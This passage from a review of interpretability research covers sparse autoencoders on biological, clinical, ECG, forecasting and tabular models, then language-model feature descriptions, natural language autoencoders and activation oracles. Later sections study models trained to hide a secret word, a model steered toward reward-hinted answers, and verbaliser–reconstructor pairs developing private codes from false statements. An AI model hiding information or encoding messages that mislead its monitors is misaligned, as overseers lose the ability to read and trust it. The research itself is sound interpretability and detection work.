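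Unmatched entries can affect the network as much as matched ones. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed each of 4,065 entries in one Geneformer layer and counted how many later entries changed. Of the 20 most influential, 8 (40%) had no database match. This is close to the 46% of all 4,065 entries that had none, though Kendiukhov calls it striking, so whether an entry has a match seems unrelated to its influence. The earlier circuit study traced only 30 well-annotated entries per layer, a selection method that would miss a large share of the influential ones.

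Boltz-2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, shows a similar gap. Unlike ESM-2, it learned from experimentally determined structures. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) found entries that match known features such as the active sites of enzymes. Of the ten entries most useful for predicting how tightly Boltz-2 expects a molecule to bind, most activated on the bound molecule, not on the protein. There were too few annotations for such molecules to determine what these entries meant.

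Choosing a dictionary by its database matches makes the problem worse. Simon and Zou kept the autoencoders that agreed best with Swiss-Prot. This method favours dictionaries that divide proteins up as biologists already do. Another dictionary might describe ESM-2 equally well and reveal more that is new, but it would score lower on agreement with Swiss-Prot.

Unmatched entries still take people a great deal of work to interpret. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that working out an entry's physical meaning still depends heavily on manual review by experts. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat entries that predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. Matched entries may also need more evidence. *SAE-RNA*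 (2025) found entries that activate on recognisable RNA structures, such as hairpins, but does not present them as newly discovered concepts. It recommends checking whether the entries stay the same under different training settings and whether they respond as expected when the pattern they activate on is altered or hidden.

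## Features in health records, physiological signals and tables

Nobody has catalogued the patterns in patient records the way biologists have catalogued what stretches of protein do. Researchers who train feature dictionaries on medical networks therefore name the features from the codes and column names in the data, from standard measurements such as heart rate, or by asking doctors. They can also check whether a feature helps predict what happened to the patient.

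### A dictionary for coded patient histories

FlatASCEND is a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that reads a patient's history as a list of coded events. It learns without labels, by predicting the next event and the time until it happens. An event may be a drug, a diagnosis or a laboratory result, with laboratory results sorted into five levels. There are at most 239 codes, so a person can easily read all those that activate an entry.

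Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath trained sparse autoencoders at ten points along FlatASCEND's residual stream (*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, May 2026). Each autoencoder uses a dictionary of 3,072 entries to represent 384 numbers, and a top-k rule allows 16 entries to be active at each event.

At the model's input, 45.7% of the dictionary entries responded to a single code, and the average entry responded to 2.9 codes. By layer 6, only 0.5% responded to a single code, and the average was 29.9. Sainsbury and colleagues describe this as a progression from codes to clinical concepts. Narrow responses are expected at the input, because the model has not yet combined an event with earlier ones and the dictionary has more than ten entries for every code. The layer 6 result is harder to interpret, since 30 codes could describe an illness or be an arbitrary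 mixture. For 92.2% of the layer 6 entries, most activations came from one category, but the categories are as broad as "laboratory" and "medication". If most events in a record are laboratory tests, even an entry that responded to random events would have most of its activations in one category.

Some entries make medical sense. One responds most to very high levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and also to a high white cell count and electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other single entry. Another responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which together keep patients on a ventilator sedated, so it describes a treatment rather than an illness. Sainsbury and colleagues chose these examples because they were unusually clear. Other layer 6 entries were much simpler, such as one that responds only to normal sodium.

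### When the record gives away the outcome

To test how much the entries reveal about a patient, Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each entry's activation over the patient's events and trained a simple classifier to predict death. They did the same with the raw activations and with a plain count of each code.

The entries did extremely well when the classifier could use the whole hospital stay. But the record of a patient who dies in hospital often ends with orders for comfort care or the withdrawal of treatment, so the classifier can detect those orders. This problem, called leakage, occurs when the input contains information that would not be available when a prediction is useful. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the first 48 hours in intensive care or, for outpatients, the first year of the record.

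| Patients and period | Dictionary entries (AUC) | Raw activations (AUC) | Code counts (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, full stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT (outpatients), full history | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT (outpatients), first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

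The entries were the best predictors only with full histories. On MIMIC-IV at 48 hours, they predicted death worse than code counts, which require no neural network. The raw activations did much better than the entries, so the dictionary lost information that the network had. The loss was small on eICU, which covers 208 hospitals whose records were not used to train FlatASCEND. The outpatient result is less certain because it rests on only 41 deaths.

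A sparse dictionary may benefit more from leakage than other representations do. An entry that activates only on comfort care orders would separate patients who died from those who survived almost perfectly. FlatASCEND's vocabulary includes a code for death, and Sainsbury and colleagues mention removing it only from the code counts. If it remained in the model's input histories, a single entry could have identified the patients who died.

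The 48-hour limit may not remove all the leakage either, because a patient who dies on the second day can have the same final orders within the first 48 hours. A stricter test would include only patients who were still alive and in hospital at 48 hours.

### Length of stay, repeated training and an intervention

The entries were much worse than the raw activations at predicting how long outpatients' care lasted, which the study calls length of stay. On the full INSPECT histories, the entries gave an R² of 0.133, compared with 0.673 for the raw activations. One explanation is that the top-k rule keeps only the strongest activations. A strong activation can indicate that an event happened, but a graded quantity such as a duration may depend on small differences across many weak activations.

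That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because keeping more entries made the predictions worse. When Sainsbury and colleagues raised the number of active entries from 16 to 64 and then 128, R² fell to 0.069 and then to −0.152, which is worse than always guessing the average. They conclude that sparse entries favour discrete events over amounts. The regression may also have overfitted, since it had eight times as many inputs as the one using raw activations. On the two intensive care datasets, using the entries lowered R² by only about 0.03, so the loss varies greatly between datasets.

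The entries also changed from one training run to the next. Across three runs with different random starts, only 21% of the layer 6 entries had a close match in every run, compared with 42% at the input. Another run might therefore produce no troponin or sedation entry. Sainsbury and colleagues advise against treating individual entries as reliable medical markers.

They also tested whether FlatASCEND uses certain entries to represent the effect of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and raises a laboratory value called the INR. If entries for a high INR represent this effect, removing them should weaken the link between warfarin and the INR in the histories the model generates.

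The usual way to remove an entry is to set it to zero and replace the network's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. This also introduces all the reconstruction's errors. In most of their experiments, Sainsbury and colleagues instead kept the original activations h and subtracted only the contributions of the chosen entries S:

$$h'=h-\sum_{i\in S}f_i(h)\,d_i$$

This reduced the background noise in the experiment by a factor of about 86, but removing the INR entries still never had an effect outside the range produced by removing random entries. The study therefore gives examples of entries that doctors can recognise, but no good evidence that the model uses them as their names suggest.

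### Building time and groups of variables into an entry

A doctor would usually describe kidney failure as several measurements changing together over some hours. An ordinary dictionary entry has no time span and can involve any number of variables. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a dictionary whose entries have a time span and a limit on the number of variables.

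They applied it to five networks that use data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or a stay of more than a week. Three of the networks first learned to forecast measurements without labels, but all five then trained on the outcomes, so the results mostly describe networks trained with labels.

The method arranges a network's activations in a grid with one row per hour and one column per variable, such as blood pressure or lactate. Each cell holds the list of activations for one measurement. The dictionary rebuilds the list in row t and column v as

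$$\hat h_{t,v}=b+\sum_k a_k(t)\,M_k(t)\,w_{k,v}\,p_k$$

Here b is a list of constants, a_k(t) is the activation of entry k at hour t, and p_k is the entry's direction. The weight w_{k,v} gives the entry's share in variable v and is zero for all but three variables. M_k(t), a number between 0 and 1, limits the entry to certain times.

Each entry has four possible time windows per patient, which the paper calls islands. A window with centre μ and width σ has the shape exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²). For example, a window centred on hour 20 with a width of 4 hours keeps all of the activation at hour 20, 61% at hour 24 and about 1% at hour 32. A small added network sets the centre for each patient, so the same entry can describe an early infection in one patient and a late one in another. The dictionary has 1,280 entries, which give 5,120 possible windows, and the model keeps 128 of these for each patient.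 An additional penalty favours entries whose variables belong to the same organ system.

This dictionary learns to rebuild activations without using the outcomes. A separate model, the selector, then learns which windows best reproduce the network's prediction.

One entry combines high lactate, slow blood flow in the skin and a drug that raises blood pressure. Yeo and colleagues interpret it as shock, and the odds of death were 6.6 times as high for patients in whom it was active. Other entries contain items that fit less well. One for severely acidic blood includes a type of insulin, which may reflect diabetes in some patients or a chance association. Another gives weight to a heart marker that nobody had measured in any of the example patients.

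To test faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues took the measurements that each method ranked as most important and replaced them with the same patient's nearest values in time. They then recorded how much the network's prediction changed, averaged over different numbers of replaced measurements. Replacing the measurements chosen by the Temporal Island method changed the predictions most for four of the five networks. On one of them, the method scored 0.086, compared with 0.063 for the next-best existing method and 0.002 for random choices. On the fifth network, STraTS, it scored only 0.016, while the best method scored 0.071. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the way STraTS mixes information from different variables.

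When the team deleted the chosen measurements instead of replacing them, the Temporal Island method led on only two of the five networks. Deletion produces less realistic records, which is a reason to prefer replacement, but the method's lead is still less general than the main result suggests.

A language model wrote a label for each entry, and four clinicians with at least ten years of experience rated 30 of the labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, but they often disagreed about individual labels. Agreement between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.11 to 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One common objection was that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the entry's variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

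The clinicians saw the same variables, example patients and death statistics that the language model had used. They could judge whether a label reasonably summarized this evidence, but the test did not require them to predict the entry's activation in a new patient. Including some labels from other entries would also have helped, by showing whether the clinicians rejected them.

### Entries in heart signals

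An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through several channels, called leads. Cardiologists can read the traces, and software can measure features such as the length of each beat, so researchers can check an entry by eye and by calculation.

Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *CADENCE*, studied CSFM, a model trained on heart signals without labels. CSFM divides each lead into pieces a tenth of a second long. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 entries on about nine million of these pieces from 150,000 recordings. Because the pieces are short, they could highlight where on the trace an entry is active.

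One entry is active on a premature beat and the pause after it, but not on the normal beats around them. Another is active on the irregular baseline between beats in atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver. A third identifies slow heartbeats with an AUC of 0.98, but is active only on the long, flat stretches between beats. Someone who saw only one highlighted stretch might call it a "flat line" entry, because the slow rhythm is visible only over several beats.

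Duan and colleagues compared the best single dictionary entry for each of 16 diagnoses with the best of CSFM's 768 raw dimensions. The entries averaged an AUC of 0.88 and the dimensions 0.78. But the dictionary had more than ten times as many candidates, and they picked the best ones by their scores on the test recordings. They also used each entry's highest activation in a recording. When they trained classifiers on all the entries or all the dimensions, they used the highest activation for entries but the average for raw dimensions. A single premature beat can produce a high maximum but has little effect on an average.

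*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) covers six heart-signal models, most of them trained without labels. For each model, Duan and Qiu trained dictionaries of five sizes at five depths, with three random starts, for a total of 450 dictionaries. The targets were 49 measurements, such as heart rate and the duration of a beat's main spike. Duan and Qiu chose the best entries and dimensions on training recordings and tested them on different patients. The table gives the average strength of correlation with the measurements, where 1 is perfect, for dictionaries of 6,144 entries.

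| Model | Best raw dimension | Best dictionary entry | Best entry of a random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| CSFM | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| ST-MEM | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

The dictionary entries beat random ones, so training the dictionary helped. But in all six models the best raw dimension did better than the best entry, even though there were eight times as many entries to choose from. CADENCE reached the opposite conclusion for one of these models, CSFM. The two papers chose candidates differently, and CADENCE tested mostly yes-or-no diagnoses, while ECG-InterpBench used mostly graded measurements. Sparse entries may suit events better than amounts here too, as Sainsbury and colleagues suggest for patient histories.

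Dictionary entries had an advantage when Duan and Qiu changed activations instead of reading them. In the five models that qualified for this test, changing a few entries altered the prediction of a chosen measurement and affected unrelated measurements less than changing raw dimensions did.

No model was best on every test, so the choice of the "most interpretable" heart model depends on what the user needs from it. HuBERT-ECG's activations were the easiest to reconstruct, ECG-JEPA's individual entries correlated best with the measurements, and ECG-FM's entries recurred most reliably across random starts. CARDIAC-FM had the largest share of measurements that had a correlation of at least 0.2 with some entry.

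CADENCE also reports an intervention in which setting one entry to zero sharply lowered a classifier's score for a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, while removing a random entry had almost no effect. But Duan and colleagues had chosen the entry because it contributed most to that score, and the classifier was a separate linear model trained on CSFM's activations. The experiment therefore confirms that the entry affects the classifier's score, but doesn't show how CSFM uses it.

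### Forecasting models

Networks that forecast electricity use or the weather learn from time series without human labels. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 entries, 64 of them active at once, at six points in Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million parameters. To name the entries, Mishra generated artificial series with known patterns, such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden changes of level, then looked for entries whose activations correlated with each pattern.

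Only 17.2% of the entries received a name. In the middle layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the series, 1,024 entries matched an upward change of level and only 45 matched a seasonal cycle. In the encoder's last layer, 1,439 entries matched a seasonal cycle. Mishra concludes that the middle layer specialises in detecting changes. But fewer than ten entries there matched a downward change, which would be odd for a change detector. Some of the 1,024 entries may instead respond to high values, which follow an upward change.

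Mishra then removed 392 entries one at a time and measured the forecast error on data from electricity transformers. The error rose every time, which Mishra takes as evidence that the model uses every entry tested. But in one test on the encoder's last layer, removing any one of 200 entries raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. The entries are unlikely to matter equally. Mishra replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and compared the result with the unaltered model, so the reconstruction's own errors may account for nearly all of the increase. The subtraction method used on FlatASCEND would avoid this problem.

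Removing many entries together gives clearer evidence about the middle layer, where the error rose from 2.61 to 25.32 as the number removed increased to 64. The reconstruction's own errors were present throughout, so they can't explain the rise. The exact figures are doubtful, because removing one entry alone had raised the error by as much as 38.61. In the last layer, removing 64 entries reduced the error from 3.62 to 2.73, but the error hardly changed as Mishra removed 200 in a larger test, so the apparent improvement may have been noise.

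Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, adapted the dictionary itself to time series. Their main tests use PatchTST, a forecasting model that divides each variable's history into short segments. TSAE has a shared dictionary for patterns that occur in several variables and a small private dictionary for each variable. It also separates the decision to activate an entry from the calculation of its strength:

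$$z=\mathbf 1[g(h)>0]\;m(h)$$

The function g decides whether the entry is active, and m gives its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to g, so it does not directly weaken active entries as the usual L1 penalty does. Another penalty discourages the entries from changing between neighbouring segments. For segments p and p + 1, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2}\right)\lVert z_{p+1}-z_p\rVert_1$$

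where D measures how different the original segments are. If they are identical, the full penalty applies. At D = 2 only about 14% of it remains, so the entries can change freely when the data change suddenly.

Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four ordinary kinds of sparse autoencoder on three electricity datasets, training each three times. When they replaced PatchTST's activations with TSAE's reconstruction, the forecasts changed 4.3 to 26.4% less than with the next-best method. TSAE's entries also switched on and off least often. However, only TSAE had a final training stage designed to preserve the forecasts. Likewise, the continuity penalty favors entries that rarely switch.

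TSAE had no consistent advantage on measures it was not trained to improve. For example, Liu and Xie tested whether an entry's strength follows a visible property of a segment, such as its slope or variability. On one dataset, TSAE's average correlation was 0.571, while an ordinary method reached 0.752. Two other methods also preserved the forecasts of DLinear, a simpler forecasting model, better than TSAE did. Liu and Xie acknowledge that better reconstruction does not establish what the entries mean.

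### Rules over the columns of a table

Studies of TabPFN used probes to look for known quantities. In *XNNTab*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) instead aimed to describe everything a table network uses. They trained a small network with labels, trained a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer, and then adjusted the output step to use the autoencoder's reconstruction. Because the reconstruction and the output step are both weighted sums, the score for each possible answer is a weighted sum of the activations of the autoencoder's entries.

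Elhadri and colleagues describe an entry by collecting the rows of the table that activate it most and searching for a rule that picks out many of these rows and no others. The examples below come from a table of 48,842 people, where the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.

| Rule for the entry | Rows that strongly activate it | Share that the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 15,294 | 76% |
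| Aged 20 or under, works at most 24 hours a week | 1,758 | 43% |
| Not in "other service" work, capital gain above 14,682 | 1,658 | 33% |
| Not an "other relative" in the household, capital gain above 26,532 | 226 | 82% |

Anyone who knows the columns can read these rules, and they avoid having to show a feature as a single unrealistic row. XNNTab's predictions were about as good as the original network's on all seven tables. On this table, XNNTab scored 0.795 and the network 0.796 on macro F1, a measure that gives the two income groups equal weight.

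The rules don't justify Elhadri and colleagues' claim that the model is fully interpretable. The rule in the third row of the table covers only a third of the people who strongly activate its entry, and nothing describes the other two-thirds. The model predicts from the entry's actual activation, which may be high for people who don't fit the rule. The search finds no rule for some entries. A direct test would replace every activation with 1 if the person fits the rule and 0 otherwise, then measure how much accuracy falls.

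Each prediction also involves many rules. A rule has two or three conditions on average, but about 29 of the 64 entries are active for a typical prediction about income. For a table of forest types, 115 entries are active. The team's earlier paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), acknowledges that several rules are redundant. Three of the rules it lists for the income table differ mainly in whether the age limit is 31, 34 or 37, which may be a case of splitting.

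### Should the dictionary fit the data?

FlatASCEND's dictionary has no built-in assumptions about time or medicine, while the Temporal Island method and TSAE have several. Such assumptions can help. When Yeo and colleagues removed the restriction that ties each entry to a few variables, the faithfulness score fell by 58 to 75%. An entry is also easier to check if it involves three variables over six hours rather than any combination of 135 variables over two days.

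A property that the designer builds in can't count as a discovery about the network. In the Temporal Island dictionary, an average of 91.9% of an entry's weight falls on one organ system, compared with 36.9% without the time windows and organ grouping. The penalty favors this concentration. Removing the time windows and grouping hardly changed the faithfulness score, so they made the entries easier to read but didn't make them explain the prediction better. Similarly, TSAE's private entries involve only one variable because the design allows nothing else.

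The restrictions can also hide a feature that the network has learned. Sepsis, for example, may affect the heart, kidneys and lungs at once. A network could represent it as a single feature, but a dictionary that favours one organ system per entry would tend to split that feature across several entries. A doctor would recognise each entry and might wrongly conclude that the network has no feature for sepsis.

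Yeo and colleagues matched the entries of dictionaries trained on different networks for the same task. Between 77 and 88% of the matched pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, but the two entries in a pair were much less alike in which patients activated them and how much they mattered to the prediction. The groups of variables therefore seem to come largely from the hospital data or the dictionary's design rather than from the network.

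In *HH-SAE*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit a structured dictionary directly to rows of patient data, without a network. Such a dictionary may find useful medical patterns but can't explain a network, though it could serve as a control for a dictionary that is meant to. If a structured dictionary finds the same entries in the raw records, or in a network with random weights, those entries are poor evidence of what the network learned in training. Simon and Zou ran the random-weights control on a protein model, and it would be just as useful for the Temporal Island method and TSAE.

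## Explaining features in words

Curators and clinicians can name only a small share of the features in a large dictionary, so researchers increasingly have language models write the descriptions. In most of this work, they give a language model the inputs that activate a feature and ask what those inputs have in common. A newer approach is to train the language model to take the activations themselves as input and describe them in words.

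### Writing and scoring a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a typical system for describing dictionary entries. They ran a language model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each entry was active. For each entry, they showed another language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed, and asked for a short description. They then tested each description on new passages.

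Descriptions based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be precise but miss weaker examples. Using passages from the whole range of activations covers more cases, but the description can become too broad to mean much.

In simulation scoring, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at every token of a new passage. The score is the correlation between the real activations a_t and the predicted ones s_t:

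$$r=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Detection scoring is simpler and needs less computation, because the model only has to predict whether a whole passage activates the feature. The score is how often it is right.

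Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on the word "bank" in text about rivers and 0 everywhere else, and its description is "the word 'bank'". In a sample of 100 tokens where "bank" appears twice, both times about rivers, the predictions are perfect and r = 1. In another sample of 100 tokens, "bank" appears ten times, twice about rivers and eight times about money. The description predicts ten activations, but only two occur. The numerator of r is 2 − 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.8, the denominator is √(1.96 × 9) = 4.2, and r is 0.43.

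Detection scoring has the same weakness. With ten passages about river banks and ten that mention no bank, the description yields 20 correct answers. If five of the second ten are about financial banks instead, it yields 15, or 75%. As with Goodfire's test against random text, a high score means little unless the comparison includes inputs that resemble the activating ones. Simulation tests often mix the strongest examples with random text, which would rarely include enough passages about financial banks to reveal the mistake.

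Paulo and colleagues also propose a test called fuzzing, in which the model predicts whether the right tokens in a passage are marked. A description that identifies the right word but ignores its context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so it helps to run both tests.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found an entry in the language model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. For such entries they use intervention scoring. They generate text with and without increasing the entry's activation, then measure how much more probability another language model assigns to the description after reading the altered text. Scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention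 makes any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe.

### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023, was the first large attempt at automatic description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, and scored the descriptions by simulation. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote.

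Even a high score did not show what a neuron was for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help the model count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2's neurons activated on all text about the concept described, and only on that text, and whether they affected how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

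Stronger models have since written better descriptions, including those that AI agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues. But every description of this kind is still a guess from examples, and the language model that writes it receives the network's activations only as a list of strengths beside the words.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an autoencoder whose code is ordinary English, and applied it to three of the company's Claude language models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The autoencoder describes all the activations at one token of one text, so its description changes from token to token and may cover many features at once, whereas a dictionary entry gets one description that should hold for every input.

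The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives a fixed prompt in which the activation list h takes the place of one word's embedding, and it writes a few short paragraphs z. The reconstructor R reads only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild h. It keeps the model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final adjustment that it learns. Training minimises the average rebuilding error:

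$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{h}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error of always guessing the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor gets no information from the text and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect.

Plain copies of the model make a poor starting point because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. The team therefore began with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five things a language model would most need to keep track of at the end of each text snippet. The verbaliser learned to write this list from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3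 and 0.4.

After that, training needed no summaries. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression. Words don't change by small amounts, so the team trained the verbaliser with reinforcement learning instead, making descriptions more likely when they led to smaller errors. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style. The variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions much more informative. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on classification questions answered from the descriptions rose only from 83% to 86% during this stage. The loss also does not reward readable text. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs drifted into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. Readability therefore comes largely from the summaries and the penalty, and the summaries already contain another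 model's guesses about what matters.

### Steering and false details

To test whether a description reflects something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it and looked for a matching change in behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and took the difference Δ. They then changed the model's activation at the line break to

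$$h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model.

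The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The team asked the model for a random odd number but hinted in the instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty. Adding the resulting difference vector produced more odd answers than adding a random vector. The behaviour is fragile, though, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

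The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

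The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. The team confirmed this by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

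### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also reads activations and writes text, but it answers the user's question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about instructions given to the model under study, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. For the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the place the activations came from. This last kind of question provides unlimited training data without human labels.

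The oracles were tested on models that hide information. One test used 20 copies of a language model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The oracle had not seen activations from these copies during training.

Asking an oracle a direct question is convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle might say yes because that seems plausible. A natural language autoencoder gets no such cue, so the word "Russian" in its description is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10 percentage points.

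Oracles invent details and give vague answers too. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced both problems by using better training questions and activations from several layers. Asking repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

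An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the information is absent. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a word. In one setting, these oracles named their own model's word in only 35% of cases, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original, unaltered model and 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words. Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. These oracles may have failed because the word was present in all of their training activations, so it never helped to tell one answer from another.

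### Does the verbaliser read the activation?

A verbaliser could produce a sensible description of an activation without learning much about the model's internal state. It could guess some of the nearby text from the activation, which is known as text inversion, and then comment on that text. For example, if the activation comes from the end of a complaint about a late parcel, a verbaliser that recovers the words "late parcel" can use common sense to write "the customer is annoyed", whether or not the model represents annoyance.

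Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their descriptions sometimes quote the passage word for word. The descriptions are too short to contain the longer passages in full, but a partial copy could still support many plausible remarks.

Models with secret words allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give several of them the same text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, took four language models and trained three copies of each to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They reused the verbalisers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for the original models, without retraining them. No prompt contained any of the three words.

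The verbaliser produced the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions in the text that all three copies shared, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, this gap must come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with a related test, which subtracts the original model's activations from the altered copy's and has the verbaliser describe the result. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

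These results show that verbalisers do more than reconstruct text, but not how much of an ordinary description comes from text inversion. Training a model to hide one word may also leave a much stronger trace than most things a researcher would like to read.

### Can a text identify an activation without explaining it?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training goal itself. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify which activation to rebuild, and a false sentence can supply it. For example, training could lead the verbaliser to produce "a story about Paris" for activations that come from recipes, and the reconstructor to rebuild those activations perfectly from that description, even though it would mislead the reader.

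Such private codes do arise in artificial settings. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trained small autoencoders on texts made from templates, so that the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false statements. When it was replaced with a separately trained reconstructor, the true statements still helped but the false ones mostly stopped mattering. The false statements had therefore acquired a meaning that only the original pair shared.

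For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so a code based on exact wording or order is unlikely. But a paraphrase of "a story about Paris" still mentions Paris, so the test could miss a code made of false statements. Dingeto's swap of reconstructors would be the better check.

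Dingeto also examined a released autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, replacing one specific claim at a time in its descriptions with a false alternative. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims noticeably changed the rebuilt activation when replaced. The true share is probably higher, since the same kind of test detected only 28% of topics known to be in the activations. Still, paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the rebuilding, while masking their content words made it fail, which suggests that it relies on the overall gist. Probes also recovered specific facts from these activations much less accurately than the gist. Many details in the descriptions may therefore be guesses about information the activation did not contain, which would fit the false details in the Claude descriptions.

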